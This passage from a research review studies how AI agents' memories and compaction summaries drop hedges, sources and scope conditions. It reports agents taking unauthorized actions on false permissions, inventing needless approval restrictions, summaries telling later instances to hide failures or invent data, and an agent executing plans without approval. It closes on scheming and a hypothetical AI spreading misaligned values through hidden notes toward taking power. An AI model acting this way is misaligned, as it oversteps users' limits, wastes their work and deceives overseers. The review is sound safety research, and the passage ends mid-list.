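In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave the same seven models a memory and a later request with one detail missing, so the agent had to take the detail from memory or ask. When the memory no longer recorded its source, the agents took the prohibited action in 50.3% of unauthorized cases and the same action in 49.4% of cases where the user had authorized it. The rates are nearly equal because the two memories had identical wording, so the agents could not tell the cases apart.

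Writing the source into the sentence, as in "A third-party report says that...", reduced the prohibited actions to 40.5% and raised the authorized ones to 53.6%. This was a larger effect than Kwon found for most models, but the researchers also tested separate labels for authority, which worked much better.

All of these agents received the relevant memory, which doesn't always happen in practice. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its own memories and then acted on them without labels, it took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). It had stored the claim in only 139 of the 350, so it acted wrongly on 42% of the claims it stored.

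### Suggestions that came from the assistant

In one of AuthMem-Bench's seven kinds of pair, the unauthorized claim is the assistant's own proposal for a lasting choice, such as a default setting for the user's account, which the user neither accepts nor repeats. The memory system makes an error if it stores the proposal as the user's decision. This case is the closest in the benchmark to an agent's own provisional thinking, because the idea starts with the assistant and nobody has confirmed it.

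The table compares the seven kinds. The first two columns show averages over all prompts and models, and the last two come from the experiment in which the researchers supplied the memory.

| Source and what it wrongly becomes | Stored | Upgraded, as a share of those stored | Wrongful actions, source removed | Wrongful actions, source in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party report → fact about the user | 54.6% | 71.5% | 52.3% | 45.4% |
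| Outside procedure → standing rule | 40.0% | 85.5% | 58.9% | 54.0% |
| Assistant's suggestion → user's decision | 27.4% | 47.4% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Unendorsed claim → operational fact | 21.3% | 77.6% | 31.7% | 28.3% |
| Mixed user and tool evidence → plain fact or rule | 19.3% | 83.1% | 49.4% | 46.9% |
| Outside suggestion → user's preference | 15.8% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 19.4% |
| Tool's observation → user's intention | 3.4% | 70.2% | 43.7% | 26.9% |

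The models stored 671 of the 2,450 assistant suggestions and upgraded 318 of those, or 47%. The average was about two thirds, so the models kept track of the source more often when the assistant had suggested something than when a third party had reported it. When the researchers required the models to store the suggestion, the share upgraded was 29 percentage points lower than with the Minimal prompt.

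However, agents were the most likely to act wrongly on these memories, and stating the source made little difference. They still went ahead in 62.6% of cases when the memory identified the idea as the assistant's suggestion. For suggestions from outside, stating the source cut wrongful actions from 48.3% to 19.4%. The task may explain part of the difference, because the assistant's suggestions concerned low-risk settings, which agents were also the most willing to change when the user had agreed.

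*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of mistake in more detail. In one of its 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to start declining sales pitches without checking with the user first. The user accepts in one version and changes the subject in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. The researchers tested four models with mem0, LangMem and two other memory systems, and counted a pair of versions as correct only if the assistant acted correctly in both.

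No combination got more than 23% of the pairs right, but most of the failures didn't involve acting without permission. Qwen with mem0, for example, got 13% of the pairs right but carried out only 26% of the ignored proposals. Most of its failures were therefore of another kind, such as not acting on a proposal the user had accepted.

Giving the models the full conversation history instead of stored memories didn't solve the problem. They still got only 3 to 14% of the pairs right, even though the user's answer, or lack of one, was in the history. Adding only the text of the proposal to the agent's memory often made things worse. For Qwen with mem0, it raised the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out from 26% to 53%. Poor note-writing is therefore only part of the cause, since an agent with the complete record can still treat an idea as agreed because it appears there.

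#### From other people's claims to an agent's own guesses

None of these experiments had a model write down a guess from its own reasoning. In AuthMem-Bench, the model that wrote the memory read the assistant's suggestion in a prepared conversation. The benchmark also tested whether the user had agreed to something, not whether a claim was true. A model could avoid inventing user decisions and still record its own untested diagnosis as a fact.

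Losing the attribution can obscure where a claim came from even in private notes, though it might matter less there because the agent can assume that it wrote most of the entries. A coding agent, for example, also records information from logs and colleagues. If "the connection pool causes the timeouts" appears beside "the server restarted at 14:05", nothing shows that the first came from the agent's reasoning and the second from a log.

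Keeping the attribution would probably not be enough to prevent a mistake. Agents in AuthMem-Bench usually acted on the assistant's suggestions even when the memory labeled them as suggestions, and most of Kwon's models ignored "a user states". But "probably" and "never verified" changed what most models did in the access task. In a note on the connection pool, "I concluded that the pool causes the timeouts" may therefore give little more protection than the flat assertion. A note that reads "the pool may cause the timeouts; not tested" is more likely to make the next session run the test.

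## Experiments on lessons that agents rewrite after every task

A note may be rewritten many more times than the experiments on memory systems tested. Some agents write a lesson after each task, merge it into their existing lessons, and read the result before the next task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this loop can damage notes even when every lesson comes from a correct solution. They measured how many tasks the agents solved, not how certain the notes sounded, so their results are indirect evidence about hedges. However, the stored lessons show clearly how scope conditions disappear.

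### Puzzles the model had already solved

The main experiment used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. The puzzles came from six families that differ in which objects the rule applies to, such as the largest object or everything inside a frame. GPT-5.4 solved each puzzle by writing a short program. After each puzzle, it received the solution and wrote a new list of lessons, in which it could keep, merge or drop old entries and add new ones.

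An agent that learns from its own attempts may store bad lessons because the attempts failed. Zhang and colleagues ruled out this cause by supplying a correct solution at every update. They also chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without memory, so the puzzles weren't too hard for it.

After ten rounds of updates, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the main text gives 54% as the success rate, and the introduction gives a failure rate of 46%. Solving 10 out of 19 fits the main text, so the abstract seems to have swapped the success and failure rates.

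When GPT-5.4 instead consolidated all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved 18 of the 19. The difference was smaller across ten repeat runs, which averaged 70.0% after a single pass and 55.8% after repeated updates. A single pass therefore does some harm, but repeated updates did worse with the same solutions, so the gap must come from how the updates were made.

The starting point of 100% is probably too high, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail at the next attempt. The researchers also assembled a larger set of all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. It averaged 58.5% on this set in those runs. If the 19 puzzles came from the same pool, its average on them in those runs was at most about 65%. The fall from 100% to 54% therefore overstates the damage, and the results for the larger set are a better guide.

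| Lessons available | Average success | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, GPT-5.4's average solve rate had hardly changed, but the model never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, so the lessons made some puzzles easier and others almost impossible. Nine more rounds also removed much of the benefit.

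### How lessons lose their conditions

After ten passes through 19 puzzles from all six families, GPT-5.4's memory had shrunk to a single lesson. The lesson was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. It included no conditions for when to do this. A new puzzle required erasing every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 followed the lesson, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests, although it passed all ten without the lesson.

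Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which lessons go wrong:

- **Wrong grouping.** When a model had to consolidate after every eight examples, it often merged lessons from different families. A model that could keep examples unmerged needed 568 of them before its store covered all six families.
- **Lost scope conditions.** A lesson that works for one kind of task loses the words that limit it to that kind, and the agent applies it elsewhere.
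- **Overfitting to a narrow stream.** When all the examples came from one family, the agent could still solve those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations.

The clearest loss of a scope condition comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. GPT-5.4 wrote ten starting notes, and the smaller GPT-5-nano rewrote them 200 times as new examples arrived. After 20 rewrites, one note still limited its advice about the desk lamp to "look-at-obj-in-light tasks", in which the agent must examine an object under a lamp. After 200, 21 of the 38 notes began "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching". "Always" had replaced the condition, so the advice covered more tasks and sounded more certain, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved looking at something under a lamp.

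The largest of three Qwen models that used these notes solved 41 of the 48 tasks with the starting version and 22 with the final one. It solved 19 with no notes. The two smaller models improved over the first 20 rewrites, then fell back to about where they were without notes. GPT-5-nano rewrote the notes, and a stronger model might have done less damage.

A record of support can also become misleading. In another system, ExpeL, models vote for rules and can edit them. One rule began as advice for tasks phrased as "examine/look at X". After 200 updates, it had become advice to prioritize actions that advance the current subgoal, which applies to almost any task. Its votes had risen from 28 to 99 because the software kept the old votes whenever a model replaced the text. The researchers estimated that about 80 of the 99 votes belonged to earlier rules.

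The researchers tested the effect of one bad lesson by deleting it. The lesson was a stored procedure for WebShop, a simulated online shop, that had the agent keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared but didn't define "suitable". Deleting it raised GPT-5.4 mini's perfect purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 in a single run.

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that a lesson's scope matters. They added agents' lessons to memory and found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones on tasks that only looked similar and on tasks the agent could already solve. Narrowing where a lesson applied repaired some of the harmful lessons while keeping their benefits. A lost condition can therefore be the main fault in an otherwise correct lesson.

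### First rewrites and later ones

Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do during each update to find out which part of the update causes the damage. They had the model update its lessons after each of 400 puzzles, then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

| Memory | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model could reword | 43.2% |
| Lessons only added, older ones visible | 50.0% |
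| Lessons added or deleted but never reworded | 64.0% |
| Lessons only added, older ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Past solutions described in prose | 70.4% |
| Past solutions as program code | 76.6% |

When the older lessons were hidden, GPT-5.4 wrote each lesson once and never revised it. This worked as well as keeping the solutions in prose, which suggests that the first rewrite lost little and later updates caused most of the damage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first rewrite also loses information, but their gap of several points appears only in the comparison with program code, and code may help a model that has to write programs.

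The researchers call rewording existing lessons the most damaging single step. Forbidding it while leaving the older lessons visible gained only 6.8 points, and also hiding those lessons gained another 20. Old lessons may therefore distort new ones even when they are not edited. The evidence for this is uncertain because hiding the old lessons brought no benefit when the model saw eight puzzles per update, and the researchers report no repeat runs for the restricted versions.

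The pattern resembles the one in the X-ray paraphrases, which kept growing more certain after the first rewrite. But the agent here also merged lessons from different puzzles, which can damage a note in ways that rewording a single claim cannot.

### Keeping the records instead

If the experience is useful but the lessons drawn from it are faulty, an agent should do better with records of past tasks than with the lessons. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting the records directly into the prompt without merging them. In four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini solved 91% of tasks with the records and 52% with no memory. With three systems that distil lessons, it solved 75% (ACE), 69% (Agent Workflow Memory) and 57% (Dynamic Cheatsheet).

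A model had already summarized each of these accounts separately, and on ALFWorld it had also added guidelines. The control therefore compares rewriting each record once with merging lessons repeatedly. Only the puzzle experiment included solutions that no model had reworded, and those gave the best result.

Using the records did not always give the highest score. On AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer apps, a version of ACE scored highest with two of the four models tested.

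Long prompts don't seem to explain the failures. Padding GPT-5.4's prompt from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens with unsolved puzzles lowered its accuracy by only 3.6 points.

### Agents that manage their own memory

A fixed update procedure might be the cause, so Zhang and colleagues also let four models inspect, revise and delete their notes as they wished. The table shows the share of 50 puzzles each model solved.

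| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose and then fell. According to the paper's caption, every model ended at or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above. GPT-5.5's score rose by a single puzzle before falling.

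Measuring from the best score also exaggerates the decline, since a flat but noisy series usually ends below its highest point. The two open-weight models, GLM and DeepSeek, each ended 11 puzzles below their best score, which is harder to attribute to chance. The same measurement problem affects a wider test of seven memory systems, all of which declined from their best score in at least one setting.

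### Replications and contrary results

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran a similar comparison over ten rounds, with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Stored lessons did worse than stored records in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and average success was 49.0% with lessons and 53.5% with records. When the agent instead wrote guidance for each task and discarded it afterwards, it averaged 59.9%. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes another benchmark in which recent history in the prompt beat several purpose-built memory systems.

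In all nine combinations that Wang and colleagues tested, however, the agent with stored lessons finished above a basic agent without memory. The evidence that records work better than lessons is therefore stronger than the evidence that lessons eventually become harmful.

Some systems keep improving. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Hippocam, a system that repeatedly consolidates its history but keeps the originals and can look them up. Over 300 medical diagnosis tasks, its accuracy rose from 87% in the first half to about 99% in the second. Of two other memory systems, Letta also gained about 11 points and A-Mem gained about 15. The second half may have been easier, and the study can't rule this out because the researchers ran the model without memory only on the first half. They also ran each system only once.

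Hippocam also changes its notes less than "repeated consolidation" suggests. On a second set of tasks, each consolidation left about 96% of the items with no detected link to recent work unchanged. Even items the agent seemed to have used stayed the same more than half the time. Leaving good notes alone may explain part of Hippocam's success, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this separately.

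*MemGuard* (2026) reports that two systems with growing memories increased their lead over an agent without memory as the number of web tasks grew. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) merged an agent's lessons into 191 guidelines, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion on AppWorld by 9.5 points. A weaker model gained more from a small selection. Their system collects the lessons before merging them, which seems closer to a single consolidation than to an update after every task.

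Decline is therefore not inevitable. It appears most clearly when a model has to revise its whole store after every few examples.

### Whether lost hedges explain the damage

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that notes can get worse while keeping their hedges. Their ScienceWorld prompt required notes to use set phrases such as "MAY BE NECESSARY" or "SHOULD BE NECESSARY". All 16 notes from the first round used "MAY", as did 14 of the 17 from the twentieth, but the average test score fell from 7.45 to −8.66. Because "MAY" appeared in almost every note, the agent could learn little from it.

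Another test suggests that telling an agent to doubt its lessons can still limit the harm from damaged ones. The researchers used software to search for a better prompt for an agent with damaged lessons, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt instructed the agent to treat any lesson "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule" and to work out the answer from the examples first. Much of the gain may have come from ignoring the lessons. An agent that ignored all its lessons would also lose the good ones, so a general warning is a poor substitute for knowing which lessons are doubtful.

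The main experiment used correct solutions, which makes it cleaner but less like an agent recording a guess about a connection pool. In a separate run that comes closer to that case, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 both its successful and failed attempts, with the wrong output from each failure, hoping it would remove bad lessons. Instead, it turned a recurring fragment of the failed code into a rule for a kind of puzzle that did not exist. Two of its final five lessons described that rule, with step-by-step instructions and no mention that the attempts behind it had failed.

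## Case studies of agents that rely on their own notes

In most of the experiments so far, researchers supplied the claims or solutions that went into memory. A working agent also records its own conclusions, and it can leave out a doubt when it turns private reasoning into visible text, before it writes any note.

### From private reasoning to visible text

Models often leave doubt out of their answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, so a model had to guess in order to answer. Only 27 of these 471 answers stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context. A note based on any of the other 444 would have no stated assumption to preserve.

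Those figures don't show whether the models expressed doubt while reasoning. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning itself. For each step, they compared how decisive the wording sounded, D, with an estimate of the model's internal confidence, C. Both run from 0 to 1, and the match between them is 1 − |D − C|. They estimated C in three ways, including restarting the model from the same point ten times and counting how often it produced a consistent step.

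One of the models, QwQ-32B, answered 86.9% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems correctly, and its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.753. On a set of very hard expert questions, it answered 11.2% correctly, and its average decisiveness fell to 0.545. Its reasoning therefore contained more doubt on the harder questions, but all three estimates of its confidence on them (0.607, 0.700 and 0.820) were higher than 0.545. The estimates vary too much for a precise comparison, but some of the model's hedging may be habitual. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) treats hedges as informative and proposes estimating a model's uncertainty from the ratio of hedging to checking language in its reasoning.

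Reasoning can also make a model more committed to its answer. *The Cost of Reasoning*, a 2026 study of models that work with images and text, found that the probability a model gave its final answer rose as the reasoning went on, at nearly the same rate for wrong answers as for right ones. The paper attributes this to the reasoning converging on a conclusion, which then makes the matching answer more likely. An agent whose reasoning points to the connection pool could therefore be surer of that conclusion by the time it writes a note, even if it has run no test. However, the study did not measure how the models worded their answers. To test directly whether doubts carry over from reasoning to text, researchers would have to compare each doubt in a model's reasoning with the wording of the same claim in its answer.

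Compaction can block this path altogether. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes Pi, an open-source coding agent whose software doesn't show the agent's reasoning to the model that writes the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two model families, Qwen3, whose software removes the earlier reasoning when the request for a summary arrives, and gpt-oss, whose software keeps it. If an agent writes "not tested" only in its reasoning, even a careful summariser in Pi or Qwen3 can't copy the hedge, because it doesn't receive it.

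### False beliefs on a simulated island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no assigned task. Each agent could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw objects. Every hour, the software restored the island and cleared the agent's context, leaving only its files. Two files served as its memory, one for events and one for knowledge and techniques.

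One agent recorded in its notes, as fact, that it could not place the island's rock. Early in the run it tried again at a greater height and succeeded. It then stood on the rock and some blocks to reach the Spire, the island's highest point, which it had failed to reach an hour before. The first attempt to place the rock may have failed because of its height or position, in which case the note should have been limited to those conditions. The agent corrected the belief only because it happened to retry an action that its notes ruled out.

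Another agent kept a false belief until the end of its thirty hours. It had written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. To test the belief's effect, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of it, then compared the edited agent with an unedited copy over five one-hour runs on each of four tasks. They did the same with useful techniques from two other agents.

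| What the researchers erased | True or false | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks by throwing, not placing | False | Built taller towers |
| Throw the rock hard to make new blocks | True | Built two five-block towers on average, down from six |
| Jump before throwing to gain height | True | Took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the Spire, up from 60 seconds, but got more objects onto it |

The copies differed only in their notes, so the results show that a written belief can change what an agent achieves. The last row also shows that a correct note can do harm when the agent applies it to a task it doesn't suit. Without the throwing technique, the agent seems to have gone back to placing objects on the Spire, which was slower but more reliable.

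The notes still helped overall. Given an hour to put as many objects as possible on the Spire, experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and new ones 3.5. The exception was building one tall tower, where two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any new agent.

Both beliefs were false and the agents recorded them as fact, but there is no evidence that either lost a hedge. Cloos and colleagues describe the notes' contents but don't trace how the agents first worded the beliefs. Each agent may have overgeneralized from a few failed attempts and written a flat assertion from the start. In a similar case on the island, an agent concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because its shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The simulation has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared measurements that weren't comparable.

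The agents' instructions conflicted on how to treat uncertainty. The template for the knowledge file told them to separate what they had verified from what they suspected, and suggested labels such as "verified" and "hypothesis". But the file describing the agent's personality included the line "Stop hedging everything with 'it depends'". The template also suggested recording each mistake with a rule for preventing it, which could encourage an agent to turn one failure into a general prohibition. And it banned dates from the knowledge file, so an agent reading an entry could not see how old it was.

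By throwing its blocks instead of placing them, the agent avoided the action that could have proved the note wrong. Erasing a belief is a stronger change than restoring a hedge. If the researchers had replaced the advice on towers with "placing may be unreliable; tried twice", they could have tested whether a hedge is enough to make the agent try placing again.

Agents did sometimes question their own records. One had celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then noticed that the cycles were too short for the block to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. It could catch the error because it still had the timings, not just a note of the achievement.

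### A decision lost in compaction

Woolford and Suzuki found their case in a working session that they had not designed to fail. An agent running the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in Pi was helping a user, played by Claude Sonnet, who got unwanted line breaks and spaces when copying text with the mouse. The agent worked out that an extension could reach the object that runs Pi's interface and replace its copy function with one that cleaned the text. It stated this plan only in its reasoning.

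Pi then compacted the session for the first time, before the agent had written any of the extension. Afterwards the agent built a workaround and told the user that the mouse copy "has no hook", meaning an extension could not intercept it. When the user objected, the agent found the method again.

The researchers restarted the session many times from just before compaction, changing only how the software compacted it. They counted a run as continuing in the same direction if the agent's finished code intercepted Pi's own mouse copy.

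| Method | What the agent could use afterwards | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | Everything | 15 of 15 |
| TC | All its visible text, short labels for tool calls, and a lookup tool that reaches its reasoning | 24 of 35 |
| TC without reasoning | The same, but the lookup tool cannot reach its reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Pi's default | A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc | A short digest, the most recent text, and a lookup tool that cannot reach its reasoning | 12 of 35 |

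TC is Woolford's own design, but the researchers registered their main comparisons in advance, and the models scored the runs without information about which method each had used. Some of TC's advantage may come from written guidance about the compacted text, though removing that guidance did not significantly lower the rate (20 of 35). Even without access to its reasoning, an agent with TC could read the visible steps it had taken because of the decision, such as a search for the object it planned to use.

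#### How a settled question became a false certainty

Most of the agents that changed direction did so because they had come to believe that an extension could not intercept the copy (8 of 11 such runs with TC, 13 of 23 with pi-vcc and 14 of 22 with Pi's default). Six of the 15 uncompacted agents had similar doubts and wondered whether the method would work, break easily or count as a normal extension, but all six decided to go ahead, most of them within a step or two.

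The agent had reached a sound conclusion, but compaction turned it back into an open question, which many agents then answered confidently but wrongly. This case therefore involves more than the loss of a hedge.

Of Pi's 35 summaries, 26 already contained the falsehood, stating flatly that intercepting the copy was impossible, and the other nine said something negative about it. The summarising model never saw the agent's reasoning, which contained both the doubts and the decision that resolved them, so it can't have dropped a hedge from that decision. It drew a false conclusion from the part of the session it could see.

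Some agents then mistook this conclusion, which the summariser had inferred but not confirmed, for their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API" for intercepting the copy, although the claim came from the summary. Twelve of the 35 agents doubted something in their summary and checked it, but they nearly always checked its account of trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle.

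However, the wording of the summary was not decisive. In the Qwen runs, a more negative summary was not clearly linked to a change of direction, and several agents overturned a flat denial within a few dozen steps. With GPT-6.1 Terra, none of the 20 agents that received Pi's default summary continued, compared with 14 of 20 that used TC without reasoning. Terra's summaries all presented the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy. Because none left the question open, the runs can't show how much that wording mattered.

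Rechecking the evidence did not reliably correct the belief either. Agents that read Pi's copying code with the plan already in mind continued in 65 of 76 runs, while those that read it without the plan did so in 38 of 86. Some concluded from the same lines that an extension could replace the copy function, and others that it was fixed. Agents that remembered the plan may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that expectations from an agent's notes can affect how it interprets a check. An agent convinced that the connection pool causes the timeouts could likewise read an ambiguous log as confirmation.

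Compaction also produced unnecessary doubt. After looking up part of its history under pi-vcc, one agent concluded that something it had verified before compaction had "never actually been verified". A lookup tool can lead an agent to add an unwarranted hedge if it returns a claim without the test that verified it.

Woolford and Suzuki chose this single case because the original agent had failed. They found only a handful of similar examples, all less clear. Their rates are useful for comparing compaction methods on this task, but not for estimating how often agents lose a decision in ordinary work.

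### Reports from deployed agents

Woolford and Suzuki also collected complaints about deployed coding agents, most of them bug reports on Claude Code. Users describe agents that, after compaction, return to rejected approaches, redo finished work, confuse who said what, or act on plans still awaiting approval. In the title of an October 2025 report, a user writes that Claude "will self execute his plan w/o approval" after an automatic compaction.

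If that report is accurate, the agent stopped treating the plan as a proposal, which is much like losing a hedge. But the title doesn't show whether the summary omitted the missing approval or the agent read that approval was missing and went ahead anyway. Redoing finished work is the reverse problem, in which the agent treats something settled as still open. These reports are individual complaints, so they show that users notice both problems, but not how common either is.

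Developers have seen related failures during training. According to Chu, OpenAI has reported a case in which a model invented restrictions on its task in a compaction summary, and the next instance followed them. A second OpenAI report describes summaries with instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and reports that better grading later lowered the rate. Unlike the invented restrictions, which were only false, the instructions to hide failures directed the next instance to deceive.

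### Invented permissions and restrictions

Chu tested how often this happens without any attack or unusual training. Agents did simulated office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. Partway through, the agent summarized its work. The next instance received only that summary and the general instructions, not the user's original request, so it depended on the summary more than many deployed agents would.

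The table compares five models on the same tasks by the share of summaries in which two AI readers both found a false permission or an unsupported restriction.

| Model | Unsupported restriction | False permission |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.3% | 0% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged. In a sample of 60 items, a human reader also found more errors than the two AI readers had agreed on.

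#### False permissions

False permissions were rare but could have serious effects. Chu reran the next instance from the same point, with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. Across two sets of runs, unauthorized actions fell from 24 of 120 to 7 of 120. When Chu replaced the same number of other sentences instead, the count was 25 of 120. Agents with the full history took no unauthorized actions. Chu decided to combine the two sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 to 11 of 48.

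The effect came from the smaller models. The 12 false permissions from gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B led to no unauthorized actions. But 11 of the 12 came from one task in which gpt-oss-20b rarely acted on a false permission either, so this is only weak evidence that larger models are safer.

Few of these permissions were invented from nothing. Chu traced 42 of them:

- **Withdrawn approvals.** In 18 cases someone had approved the action and then withdrawn the approval. The agent had seen the withdrawal, but 13 of the 18 summaries didn't mention it. These are old truths left uncorrected.
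- **Comments without authority.** In 21 cases someone who could not approve the action had made a remark such as "cron tweaks don't need approval". The agent gave the remark more authority than its source had.
- **No clear origin.** Three cases fitted neither pattern.

In one example, Ben Mehta allowed an agent to rename a folder, then withdrew permission two steps later. The summary included his approval, on condition that a maintenance window was open, but left out the withdrawal. The condition made the false permission look careful. The next instance renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none after Chu replaced the sentence about the approval.

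#### Restrictions that began as guesses

Unsupported restrictions mostly waste time, because the agent asks for approval it doesn't need. On the first set of tasks, replacing these restrictions with filler reduced the number of runs with such requests from 251 to 151 out of 256. A planned test on new tasks found no significant effect (from 126 to 119 out of 148 runs), and a later test found a small effect that depended on a few tasks.

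Most restrictions on the new tasks followed a rejected request. For example, after an agent's request to publish to the wrong place was refused, it wrote in its summary that publishing to the right place needed approval. One of these summaries misapplied the restriction without overstating its certainty, since it kept the hedge that the agent would "likely need confirmation" from the document's owner. The next instance still asked for confirmation in all four runs.

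The first set of tasks provides better evidence of lost hedges. For 46 of its 64 unsupported restrictions, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the action with approval, and the first mention was hedged in 28 of those 46. One agent had thought, "Before publishing, I might need approval". Summaries of these tasks turned the idea into a requirement or an instruction for the next instance, such as a next step to request approval to publish the draft.

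However, Chu found these links by matching words, which does not show that the guess caused the restriction. In 29 of the 46 cases, the summary came from a Qwen3 model that no longer had access to the earlier reasoning, so it can't have copied the guess and dropped the "might". It may have generated the same guess again, or inferred the restriction from the agent's visible actions. Only the other 17, from gpt-oss-20b, could be cases where summarising directly removed a hedge, and some of those guesses may not have been hedged in the first place.

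The agents' general instructions included "Some actions need approval" without naming the actions, which probably contributed to both the guesses and the restrictions. Chu replaced this with a sentence stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. The share of summaries with an unsupported restriction then fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the first set of tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the new ones. Agents requested the approvals that the ledger required about as often as before.

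## Whether a passing thought about goals could become a standing aim

In Chu's tests, "I might need approval" turned into a requirement, but the effect ended with the task. Some tentative thoughts concern matters that outlast a task, such as the agent's goals, how people supervise it and what they allow it to do. If a note presented one of these thoughts as settled, every later session could read it, and the agent might acquire an aim that nobody gave it.

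### Scheming and aims that outlast a task

An AI system is scheming if it pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the word more narrowly, for models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model needs a "beyond-episode goal", which means it cares about what happens after the episode ends. An episode is roughly the stretch of activity that training rewards or penalizes as a unit. Carlsmith argues that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals could motivate scheming.

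For a working agent, the comparable boundary is the end of the task. The aim "Stop the timeouts" ends when the timeouts stop, but "Keep my access to the production server in case they return" continues after that and could affect how the agent responds when someone later asks it to give up that access. This still isn't scheming if the agent states the aim in a file that its users read, because scheming also requires concealing the aim.

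Carlsmith's report is mainly about goals that form during training, but later writers have asked whether memory could produce them afterwards. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that agents with memory will accumulate beliefs and behaviours that may change their effective alignment, or how well they act as their developers intended. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how long-term memory could make a rare disposition more common or more powerful. In its example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally writes a prominent note in a memory that people can't read to make later instances care more. The concern might eventually become strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company.

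An AI that deliberately writes a goal into its notes doesn't need a hedge to disappear. A goal that persisted because a hedge was accidentally lost would require less planning, but no agent would be working to make it persist. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. Its later article, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls the spread of misalignment during deployment the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile AI, though still quite unlikely with current models.

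### Beliefs, intentions and values

The effect of losing a hedge depends on the kind of thought it qualified.

| Kind of thought | With the hedge | Without the hedge | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | "The user probably allows this" | "The user allows this" | Asking the user |
| Intention | "I might try turning off the slow checks" | "Turn off the slow checks" | Reconsidering the plan |
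| Value | "I'm not sure that close review is worth the delay" | "Close review isn't worth the delay" | No record can settle it |

If a note drops the hedge from a belief, the belief may be false, and evidence can show this. A hedge on an intention means that the agent has not decided yet. If the note drops that hedge, a later session may carry out a plan that no one decided on. A hedge on a value shows that a preference is weak or mixed, so removing it gives the preference more weight against other considerations, possibly in many unrelated tasks.

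Most experiments on hedges and memory concern beliefs. In the ones closest to intentions, memory systems stored users' plans as facts, and agents treated assistants' suggestions as decisions. None of them tested values. However, a belief stored with too much certainty can be harmful even if the agent gains no new aim, because an agent that wrongly thinks it has permission may go ahead with its task.

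### The argument in six steps

For a passing thought to become a standing aim through a lost hedge, all of the following would have to happen:

1. An agent has a tentative thought about its aims, its overseers or what it may do.
2. The agent or its software writes the thought down.
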